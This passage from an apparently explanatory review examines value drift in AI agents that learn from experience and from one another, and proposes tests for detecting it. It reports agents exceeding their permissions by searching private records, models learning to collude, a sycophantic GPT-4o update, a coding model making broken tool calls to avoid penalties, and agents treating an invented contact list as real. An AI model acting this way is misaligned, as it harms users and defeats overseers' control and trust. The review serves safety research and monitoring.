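The extra fine-tuning recovered about 70% of the lost safety. The instruction about coding memories recovered only 28% of the lost refusals, but it did not reduce the agent's success on software problems. A warning to check for danger worked better on outside tools, raising the best model's refusals from 7.28% to 69.0%. No repair in the table fully restored an agent's safety.

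### The same task, run again

Two studies ran the same model repeatedly, but without letting it learn between tasks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exceed their permissions when nobody has asked them to. One agent, told to draft a follow-up email, also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The researchers wrote 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut of this kind and a permitted way to finish, and ran each of 13 models four times on every task.

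The three models that overstepped most did so in 55–61% of runs. On tasks where one of them overstepped at least once, it did so in an average of 83–86% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs overall. If its rate had been the same on every task, it would have overstepped at least once in four attempts on 97% of tasks, but it did so on only 66%. The outcomes therefore depended mostly on the task and the model rather than on chance.

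Cao and colleagues also report that each model's overall rate varied little between repeats, with a standard deviation below 0.02. This is weak evidence that the models behave consistently on individual tasks, because averaging over 648 tasks would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 even if a coin toss decided every case. The high rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which their trial agents had sometimes overstepped.

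In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) found that chance played a larger role. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. Lee analysed three runs per task by each of 22 models on 108 tasks and selected the 22.5% of model-task pairs with both successes and failures. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used, then measured how closely each run kept to that list.

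Successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart for the first half of the task, but the failed runs then strayed further from the usual tools. Using one unusual tool raised the chance that the next would also be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, so small deviations tended to grow. Lee estimates from existing runs that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has yet tested this by restarting runs.

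The two results are compatible. Lee deliberately studied the pairs whose outcomes varied, and the other 77.5% gave the same result in all three runs. Cao and colleagues measured a tendency that a model already has when it starts a task, while Lee measured how chance disturbances grow during the task.

Neither study observed value drift, because each new run started from the same state, but both suggest what a learning agent might write into its memory. If 100 copies find the same forbidden shortcut and record it as a success, those memories will shift them all in the same direction. If one copy happens on an unusual method and records that, it will drift independently of the others. Self-reinforcing detours would make independent drift faster than the simple model predicts. If each day's change had a correlation of 0.227 with the previous day's, the long-run variance would grow about 59%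 faster than σ²t.

### Whether small losses compound

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a 1% loss of safety per generation, too small for most monitoring to detect, would compound to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), but the 1% rate is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the calculation assumes a loss in every generation.

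If each generation were equally likely to lose or gain 1%, the average would not change, and a typical lineage would end about 7% above or below its starting point. Losing 40% would require 50 losses in a row. A small bias in direction matters more than the size of each step. If 60% of generations had losses and the other 40% had gains, the average loss would be about 10%.

The experiments suggest that agents often drift in the same direction, but not at a constant rate. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, refusals fell by about 18% of their starting level in the first 200 steps. At that pace they would have reached about 59% by step 500, but they levelled off at 70–75%. The paper still predicts further losses from longer training.

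Some lineages don't decline at all and others recover, neither of which would happen under a steady 1% loss. In *DoppelVet* (2026), agents modified themselves for ten generations, with each accepted version becoming the starting point for the next. Without monitoring or rollback, 30.39% of the lineages degraded at some point and the rest did not, at least by the paper's tests. Under a simple filter that judged each new version on its own, 10.78% degraded at some point but only 4.74% were still worse at the end, so more than half of the affected lineages had recovered.

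*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that a small number of lineages had severe losses of capability while average performance improved. Capability is not the same as values, but an operator who tested one copy or looked only at the mean would miss this pattern. Stricter checks on new versions cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agents then missed 16.5% of the available improvements.

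*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a simulation in which the stability of agents declined at an increasing rate. Rath modelled 847 office workflows in which teams of agents passed work to one another, and scored the teams' stability on an index of 12 measures, including the consistency of answers, the choice of tools and the need for human correction. The index compared later behaviour with the first 20 interactions. It fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. Drifting teams completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

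These figures are projections from the simulation's assumptions, not measurements of deployed agents. The index also measures only the amount of behavioural change, not its direction, so two teams that moved in opposite directions could receive the same score. Even real data on this index could therefore not distinguish independent drift from common drift.

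## Experiments on agents that learn from one another or from a shared store

Averaging over 100 agents cuts independent drift to a tenth only if random changes in one agent don't influence the others. This condition fails when agents see each other's answers or read from a shared store. A choice that one agent makes by chance then becomes evidence for the next agent, and the whole population can end up agreeing on something that none of them preferred at the start.

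### How copying turns chance into agreement

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka describes a minimal model of this process. N agents have to name one object, and each holds a probability for every available name. They then interact in pairs, many times over:

1. Chance selects one agent as speaker and another as listener.
2. The speaker picks a name at random, according to its own probabilities, and sends it.
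3. The listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that name.

With α = 0.2, a listener that gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each and hears "cat" moves to 60% for "cat".

Each exchange moves the population mean by α/N times the gap between the message and the listener's old probabilities. This gap averages zero because speaker and listener come from the same population and a speaker's messages match its probabilities on average. Without bias, the expected mean therefore does not change.

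Individual runs do move, because the speaker sends a single name and not its full probabilities. Suppose all the agents start at 50–50. The first listener hears "cat", say, and becomes a little more likely to say "cat" when its turn comes. If agents sent their probabilities instead, every listener would hear 50–50 and nothing would change. As the population leans further towards one name, speakers pick the other less often, so the lean is less likely to reverse. Tanaka proves that full agreement is certain when α = 1, meaning that listeners copy what they hear. Each name's chance of winning then equals its average probability at the start. For smaller α there is no such proof, but simulated runs also tend to settle on one name.

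A larger population only delays the movement of the mean here, whereas in the drift model it keeps the mean closer to where it began. Tanaka estimates that the number of interactions N agents need to reach agreement is proportional to N²/α². With two names and α = 0.2, 8 agents would need about 320 rounds (each with as many interactions as there are agents) to put roughly 95% of their average probability on one name, and 100 agents would need about 4,000. In both cases, the population mean ends up about as far from 50% as it can go.

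If the retailer's 100 copies swapped refund decisions like this, merging them afterwards would achieve nothing, since they would already agree. Resetting them all would undo the agreement, but they would then converge again at random and might settle on the opposite policy. Splitting the copies into ten groups of ten that don't swap decisions with other groups would help more. Each group would still settle on one policy, but the policies would differ between groups, so the overall mean would typically end within about 16 points of 50%.

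### When a slight bias decides the winner

Tanaka then adds a bias h, which multiplies a speaker's odds of sending the favoured name by e^h, and lets each message contain m names instead of one. If two names start level, the favoured one wins with a probability of about

1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α))

The exponent measures the strength of the bias relative to the noise. In each round, the bias shifts the mean by an amount proportional to αh, while random sampling adds variance proportional to α²/(mN). The ratio of the shift to the variance is therefore proportional to mNh/α. A larger population or longer messages increase the influence of the same bias relative to the noise, while faster learning reduces it.

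The table uses illustrative values of h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and m = 1.

| Agents | mNh/α | Chance that the favoured name wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 800 | 40 | Near certainty |

The main influence on the population shifts from chance to bias at around N = α/(mh), or 20 agents in this example. In smaller populations, contact spreads chance changes in individual agents, with an effect something like a common shock. In larger ones, it amplifies a slight bias until the agents move together in the favoured direction. With h = 0.01, an undecided agent sends the favoured name 50.25% of the time. A tester would need about 160,000 trials of a single agent to detect that bias reliably, yet a population of 100 would nearly always settle on that name.

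Tanaka tested the model's predictions on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents named an object using invented five-letter labels, remembered the last ten labels they had heard, and got no reward for agreeing. In one set of runs with 24 GPT-4o agents and three labels, each label won at least once.

For both models, Tanaka varied the group size from 2 to 32, with five runs at each size. Doubling the group cut early movement per interaction to about a quarter and roughly quadrupled the interactions needed for agreement, as the theoretical model predicts. In a test with four GPT-4o agents and up to four labels per message, the agents also moved more slowly when each message contained more labels.

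A separate experiment tested for the crossover, using only GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winning label varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. The evidence on how group size decides the winner therefore comes from one model, while the evidence on the speed of agreement comes from two. An agent also gives up nothing by adopting an arbitrary label, but it may keep a trained value despite a neighbour's example.

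### Preferences that appear only in groups

Tanaka's work builds on an experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which used a version of the naming game. In each game, two agents from a group of 24 each choose one of ten letters. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five games but is not told that it belongs to a group. Groups agreed on one letter with all four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of 200 also agreed.

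Populations settled on some letters more often than chance would predict, even when the models showed no preference on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. An agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game and 48.7% in its second, neither measurably different from an even split, but 56.3% in its third. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. Agents that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%.

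The model shows the preference only in response to a particular history, so a test with an empty memory will miss it. A pre-release test in which isolated copies learn from simulated customers might also miss it, because those copies never have to settle a disagreement with another agent.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how a group's preference between two words depends on its size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible history of up to five games, 1,365 histories in all, so that they could simulate very large populations without running the model each time. Across 11 pairs of socially charged words, interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there had been none. For example,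 a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models that started with nearly the same preference could also diverge. All four were about equally undecided between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen or Phi mostly settled on "her", and groups running GPT-4o or Llama mostly settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Tanaka's formula predicts a similar curve but a faster rise than this game showed. With its bias set to fit the three-agent result, the formula gives 79% at 10 agents and near certainty at 100. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words, and large Llama groups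 never agreed on two of the word pairs.

A small trial can therefore mislead an operator. Ten agents might settle on different conventions in different trials, which looks like harmless chance, while 1,000 agents of the same kind would all settle on the same one. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what the group settles on and what its members prefer alone. They don't claim that the group's choice is worse by human standards.

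### Majorities that outlast their cause

A group can also keep a position that its members would individually reject. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent with no memory of earlier steps saw all the others' current opinions and declared its own.

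For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested, one formula described an agent's chance of choosing the first opinion:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + b))]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and b is the agent's own bias. If β is large and b is small, the group can stay stuck on the opinion its members are biased against.

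For illustration, take β = 2 and b = 0.2, and suppose the favoured opinion is to refuse refunds that break policy. An agent that sees an even split refuses 69% of the time. But if only 6% of the other copies are refusing, the agent refuses 6% of the time, so the group stays at 6%. It returns to refusing only if something first raises the share of copies refusing above about 29%. With b = 0.3, the group returns to refusing from any starting point.

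De Marzo and colleagues estimate that such traps exist for more than 60% of the opinion pairs in Gemma 3 27B, about 60% in a Gemini model and 30% in a ChatGPT model. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved towards self-identification, but groups that started with 90% favouring biological sex classification almost always stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups went back to renewables from every starting point.

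Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. When the researchers added 35 agents that always argued for biological sex classification to a group of 50, the group switched sides, and it did not switch back after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed position moved the group only while they were present. Flint Ashery and colleagues had found similar tipping points in the naming game, where the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn an established name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name.

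Resetting agents one at a time could fail if each fresh copy can see what the others are doing. The agents in this experiment had no memory, so each was in effect a fresh copy every time it spoke, and the group still stayed stuck. In the refund example, to push refusals past 29%, the retailer would have to reset a little over a third of the copies at once and have them decide before they saw the others' answers.

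### Copying what pays

In the naming games, any reward the agents receive is for agreeing with one another. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether agents would abandon a trained behaviour when experience showed that another behaviour earned more reward.

The researchers first tested agents individually. An agent could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7 units, or by reasoning without it, at a cost of 0.2. It worked through up to five easy problems that did not need the tool, kept the results in its context, and then faced hard problems on which the tool often helped. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B as released and after two kinds of extra training, DPO and GRPO, designed to encourage tool use.

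| Model | Use of the tool on hard problems | Correct answers on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

All four moved in the same direction without any contact, which matches the top-right cell of the earlier grid. The extra training raised the starting rate, but the higher rate did not last. However, skipping a tool to save effort is closer to a bad habit than to a change of values, and a history of five easy problems is very short.

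In the group experiment, eight agents running Qwen3-8B decided each round whether to collude. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough agents colluded and by 0.8 otherwise, while everyone else's capital stayed the same. All the agents then saw the others' choices. Han and colleagues ran three rounds, with thresholds of two, four, six or eight colluders.

When success required only two or four colluders, collusion rose over the rounds, even among agents trained against it. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to near zero. So agents learned from the shared history either that collusion worked or that it failed, depending on how the first round went. In one group that needed four colluders, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some of the agents that joined late cited the earlier success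 in their reasoning.

Chance in the first round probably matters a great deal. At a threshold of four, 35.7% of the GRPO-trained agents colluded at first. If they chose independently at that rate, about 31% of groups would reach the threshold in round one, and collusion would fail in the rest. One agent's choice could then move two groups of identical agents in opposite directions. Han and colleagues report average rates, not how many groups moved each way, so this is only a calculation.

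The evidence is also limited. The opening collusion rates at this threshold (76.8% for the original model, 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO) correspond to 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 choices, and a single run of the seven game scenarios would produce 56 choices. In the published example, the agents describe their options as sharing or keeping information, so some of them may have seen collusion as ordinary cooperation.

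A third experiment gave a more encouraging result. Han and colleagues divided eight agents into two sides, one meant to raise a number and the other to lower it. Over six rounds of bargaining, agents running GPT-4.1-mini or the original Qwen3-4B increasingly made proposals that went against their own side, most often when one agent faced seven opponents. Qwen agents with extra training in keeping to their roles rarely broke them in any round. Training against social pressure can hold for at least a few rounds, and the paper gives this result too little weight in its general conclusion that alignment is fragile.

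### A bias passed through a shared store

Agents can influence one another through a shared store without exchanging messages. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a preference for long answers could pass from one agent to another this way.

Liu built two memory stores from answers to open questions. For the first, an agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured length chose which to keep. The second was built in the same way, but with an unbiased evaluator. Another agent then answered new questions after retrieving five memories from one store or the other, and Liu measured the distance between the two resulting sets of scores. A distance of zero means the biased store made no difference.

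| Model and bias | Distance | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Chat, long answers | 13.18 | 3 |
| The same, with memories summarised before storage | 2.03 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, long answers | 0.00 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, long answers | 0.00 | 1 |
| Appeals to authority, five set-ups | 0.00 | 15 |

The preference for length spread in the oldest model but not in the two newer ones. Summarising the memories removed about 85% of the effect, presumably because summaries are short. A preference for appeals to authority, such as "studies show", did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. An earlier single run gave a distance of 11.45 for authority, but Liu could not reproduce it and does not count it as a finding.

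The size of even the positive result is uncertain. The biased memories averaged 298 words and the clean ones 290, a small initial difference. Other parts of the paper give distances of 6.82 and 9.7 for what seems to be the same comparison between fully biased and clean memories.

Liu also varied the share of biased memories in the store. The distance rose roughly in proportion, from 1.2 when a fifth of the memories were biased to 9.7 when all of them were. If that pattern holds for smaller shares, a shared store would dilute one copy's quirk among the notes of 99 others, but not a bias in the customer ratings that all 100 copies learn from, because that bias would be in every note.

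Liu tested a possible repair by having a language model rewrite the biased memories to shorten long passages while keeping the facts. The remaining distance was 0.70, about a tenth of the original 6.82. The paper's discussion treats 0.70 as the distance from clean memories, and the reported 90% success rate makes sense only on that reading. However, the paper's formula for this test compares the rewritten memories with the biased ones, in which case a small distance would mean failure. Rewriting requires the operator to know which bias to look for.

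Liu's suggestion that moving to a newer model may be the simplest protection is probably too optimistic for value drift in general. Newer models may simply have firm habits about answer length, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmless memories raised harmful compliance even in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu's experiment also had one agent writing and one reading, so it shows that a bias can pass through a store but doesn't test what happens when many agents keep writing their altered behaviour back into it.

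### Conversations that changed few values

Contact between agents does not always change their values much. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury created 1,238 simulated people, or personas, from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. The personas held 3,895 conversations, about six each, on topics such as pensions and automation. After every conversation, a persona updated its private memory and recorded there whether it meant to revise its values.

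The researchers ran the simulation with three models and used another model to judge the values each persona expressed. With GPT-4o, 1.9% of personas had drifted from the values they expressed in their first two conversations, compared with 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B. Under a looser standard, which counted a balanced position as compatible with either side, no more than 2.4% of personas had drifted with any model.

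Most of the error was there from the start. In their first two conversations, only 44% of personas expressed their assigned values with GPT-4o, 45% with Gemini and 32% with Gemma. The errors also skewed toward traditional and survival values. Personas with these values made up 10.3% of the assigned population, but 18.4% of the final one with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Later drift can explain only a small part of this increase. With Gemma, for instance, the group's share grew by 29 percentage points, while just 6.4% of personas drifted.

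The shared lean probably comes mainly from how the models portray people, though a researcher who compared only the assigned and final values might attribute it to conversation. Atif and colleagues found that removing details such as age and religion from the descriptions raised the share of faithful personas to 71% with GPT-4o and 68% with Gemini. Drift also looked slightly higher without these details, but this test had only 82 personas, so the drift rates of 3.7% to 8.5% represent three to seven personas.

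These agents moved little, whereas agents in the naming games agreed completely. One likely reason is that each persona's description stayed in the model's context throughout, which works like a partial pull back toward the persona's original values. Agents in a naming game have nothing to return to, and in some versions they earn points for matching. Six conversations may also be too few to produce much change. An operator might therefore be able to slow social drift by keeping an agent's original instructions in its context, although the experiment never tested this by removing the values from the descriptions.

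### Drift in shared conventions

Agents that work together can also change what they treat as true or what their words mean. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this shared-understanding drift. It can happen even if each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has, because the agents' shared reference points gradually stop matching the facts or what their operator meant.

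Their example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look the list up. Claude found no list, but created an empty file whose name suggested it contained one. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

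The incident shows how one agent's error can spread through a group by way of a shared store, although a false belief about a list is not value drift. Using different models did not prevent the spread. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each shared file with its maker and the evidence it rests on, and regularly checking shared facts and terms against an outside source.

A change in how agents interpret a word could alter their behaviour without changing their stated values. Suppose the retailer's policy allows refunds without a receipt in "exceptional circumstances". One copy applies the phrase to a customer who is moving house and records the case in the shared store. Other copies treat the case as a precedent, and after a few months they count any inconvenience as exceptional, although every copy still states the policy correctly.

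*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a way to detect when agents start to mean different things by the same term. The agents apply their terms to the same set of events and rely only on those they apply in nearly the same way. Repeated tests detect later drift, and the agents can renegotiate terms that fail. The method cut disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% in fine-tuned language models. But like any comparison among the copies, it would miss a change in meaning that they all shared, so the retailer would also have to test the saved copy.

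People may find it hard to notice such changes just by talking to the agents. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players describe pictures to each other. Human pairs and AI pairs developed shared shorthand, but mixed human-AI pairs did not. Prompting the models to write more like people made their messages as short as human ones, but mixed pairs were still less accurate and shared fewer words than human pairs or AI pairs.

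## Deployed systems, and how to tell the two kinds of drift apart

Researchers chose what the agents learned from in the experiments so far, but customers supply much of that material in commercial systems. The clearest recorded influence toward common drift came partly from users' ratings of ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published the following week. Every copy of the model ran on the same weights, so the change reached all its users together.

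A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user ratings may therefore not be the only cause.

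Before release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people still using the old one. The users liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it.

The A/B test ran an unchanged version alongside the new one, which is the main requirement of a good drift test. But it scored the model on user approval, which was also part of what had changed the model, so any move towards pleasing people would register as an improvement, however large.

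By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began resetting the model to the previous saved version, which took about 24 hours. Averaging the deployed copies would not have helped, because they were identical.

The GPT-4o episode is an imperfect example of drift in learning agents. The model did not learn by itself between releases, and Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from continual learning for that reason. A single jump also looks the same as a common shock. The case for calling it a push is that another round of training on the same mix of signals would probably have moved the model further in the same direction, but OpenAI stopped after one step, so nobody observed a second.

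### A habit that grew over several versions

A later, less serious case lasted long enough to show a direction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time, but the increase with GPT-5.4 was larger.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

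The habit spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

The goblin mentions did not stop as soon as OpenAI removed their cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

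The goblin habit is a matter of style, not values, but it shows how drift could survive a reset. The training data preserved the habit after the pressure behind it had gone, and old transcripts could do the same for a retailer's agents after they are reset.

### Retraining several times a day

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Cursor can update its Composer model every five hours. In each cycle described by Jackson and colleagues, Cursor uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions and tests the new version before releasing it. Cursor keeps the cycles short so that the model learns mostly from its own recent behaviour, because training on an older version's behaviour raises the risk of over-optimising.

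Comparing each version only with the one before would miss slow drift here, as it did with the retailer's merged versions. A new version every five hours adds up to 144 in 30 days, so a shift of 0.1 points per version would total about 14 points.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its Composer model called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

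Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the reward, because people who need working code will notice. This is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less convincing for advice, because people may reward an answer that harms them, as the GPT-4o episode shows.

A change shared by every copy can also be what the developer wants. Cursor uses similar training for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Cursor's September 2025 summary, one version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Composer also learned to edit less for all users, but Cursor stepped in to stop that decline.

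### Shared memory as a product

Agents with fixed weights can also influence one another through products that pool their memories. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes one that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in beta in August 2026. Its shared hub holds facts and preferences from conversations, procedures taken from completed work, structured documents, and maps of a codebase. Each agent receives only the items that suit its job.

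New items are private until someone chooses to share them, and procedures also go through a review first. Both rules should slow the spread of one agent's quirks. The review matters most for values, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience weakened refusals mainly through memories of how to do things. But each of those memories looked harmless, so a reviewer who reads procedures one at a time might approve all of them.

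Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or expire an item that other agents have already reused, or how to resolve a conflict between two memories. Software developers raised these gaps within hours of the launch, but they were worried about wrong facts. Nobody has yet reported value drift in the product.

### The study that is missing

No published study appears to follow many deployed copies of one agent and separate their common change from their independent change, though three recent works come close.

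*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment with the right structure, but in a simulated world. Thirteen copies of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 each explored the same island for 30 hours, with no contact between them. Every hour the experimenters reset the island and the session but kept each agent's notes and programs. Twelve of the agents recorded a way of combining a jump with a movement. The thirteenth never did, and it never reached a raised platform. Twelve separate copies therefore learned much the same lesson, though it was a skill and not a value.

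*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran thirteen agents with different initial personalities on the social network Moltbook. To prevent drift, the researchers barred the agents from editing their own identity files. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) introduces a benchmark that follows agents over 50 to 200 sessions, with events such as a model upgrade or a memory wipe partway through. It measures how reliably an agent uses what it has stored, which is closer to capability than to values.

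### A test that separates the two kinds of drift

The retailer could run the missing study on its own 100 copies. It needs a fixed set of test cases and the saved copy. Each month it would take these steps:

1. Duplicate every agent, including its weights, memory and instructions, and give each duplicate a private copy of any shared store.
2. Switch off learning in the duplicates.
3. Give the duplicates and the saved copy the same cases, several times each.
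4. Record the scores and delete the duplicates, while the original agents carry on working.

Testing duplicates of the agents keeps the tests out of the original agents' experience. Oxford AIGI warns that an agent under constant evaluation might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

The saved copy's scores should stay level from month to month. If they move, something about the test has changed, such as the model that grades the answers. Chance variation between test runs also adds a constant amount to the measured spread. The retailer can estimate this amount from repeated runs of the saved copy and subtract it.

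The retailer can then look at four things. The table shows what the drift model predicts when each source of change acts alone. The last column is the factor by which the agents' average squared distance from the saved copy grows when the time doubles.

| Source of change | Population mean | Spread | Correlation between agents' changes | Squared distance when time doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drift | Stays near the saved copy | Grows with t | None | × 2 |
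| Common push | Moves steadily | Unchanged | None | × 4 |
| Common shocks | Wanders | Unchanged | Positive | × 2 on average |
| Push that affects some agents more than others | Moves steadily | Grows with t² | None | × 4 |
| Each agent repeats its own early habit | Stays near the saved copy | Grows with t² | None | × 4 |

No single column is enough to tell the two kinds of drift apart. Squared distance growing with t² suggests persistent drift, but the cause could be a common push or 100 separate habits, and distinguishing them requires the mean. Mixtures of random and persistent drift also give factors between 2 and 4 when the time doubles. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 2.4 between days 25 and 50, by 3 between days 100 and 200, and by 3.6 between days 400 and 800.

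Monthly figures for the spread and the mean are enough to estimate all three quantities in the model. Suppose the spread rises by 30 each month, so σ² is about 1 a day. The mean moves by an average of 3 points a month, so μ is 0.1 a day. The variance of those monthly movements is 7.8, or 0.26 a day. Independent drift accounts for σ²/N = 0.01 of the daily figure, which leaves γ² = 0.25. By the earlier formula, the correlation between agents' daily changes is then 0.2.

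A year of tests gives only twelve monthly movements, so these estimates are rough. The average movement of 3 points would have a standard error of about 0.8, which is small enough to establish a push, but the estimate of γ² could easily be off by 40%.

### How long it takes to detect a push

In the drift model, the distance the push has moved the mean reaches twice the mean's standard deviation when

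t = 4(γ² + σ²/N)/μ²

The next table uses μ = 0.1 and a total variance of 1 a day for each agent.

| Agents tested | Variance of the mean per day | Days until the push reaches two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 1 | 400 |
| 100 agents, all variance independent | 0.01 | 4 |
| 100 agents, half the variance common | 0.505 | 202 |
| 1,000 agents, half the variance common | 0.5005 | 200 |
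| 100 agents in 10 groups, half the variance common within each group | 0.055 | 22 |

Testing more agents that share a store hardly helps, because they all receive the same shocks. Ten groups with separate stores receive separate sets of shocks, which partly cancel in the overall mean. This works only if the shocks arrive through the stores. A product recall that fills all ten stores with notes about faulty kettles would still count as one shock.

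These figures are also optimistic. On the day in the table, the retailer has only about an even chance of seeing a shift of two standard deviations, since random changes are as likely to offset part of the push as to add to it. Reaching a nine-in-ten chance takes about 2.7 times as long, which is 11 days for the 100 independent agents and about 540 days for those on one store.

Checking repeatedly creates the opposite error. If there is no push and the retailer tests monthly for a year, there is about a one in five chance that at least one test will find the mean more than two standard deviations out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses a test whose error rate stays within its limit no matter when the tester stops. In its trials of agents' reliability, the measured error rate was at most 4.71%.

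An easier mistake is to calculate the standard deviation of the mean from the differences between agents, as in an ordinary survey. Common shocks move all agents equally, so they don't affect those differences. With 100 agents and half the variance common, the retailer would get a figure ten times too small, and would report a steady push in 84% of cases where there was none.

The population has really moved in those cases, though, and the retailer can find this out quickly by comparing its agents with the saved copy. It may want to reset them for that reason alone. Finding out whether they will move the same way again after the reset takes much longer.

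Separate groups can also help identify where a push comes from. The retailer could assign customers to copies at random, give half the copies shared stores (several small ones, for the reason above) and leave the other half with private notes. The difference between the halves would estimate how much of the push comes through sharing. Any movement common to both halves would have to come from something else, such as the customers or the model's own tendencies.

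### Why one history is so hard to read

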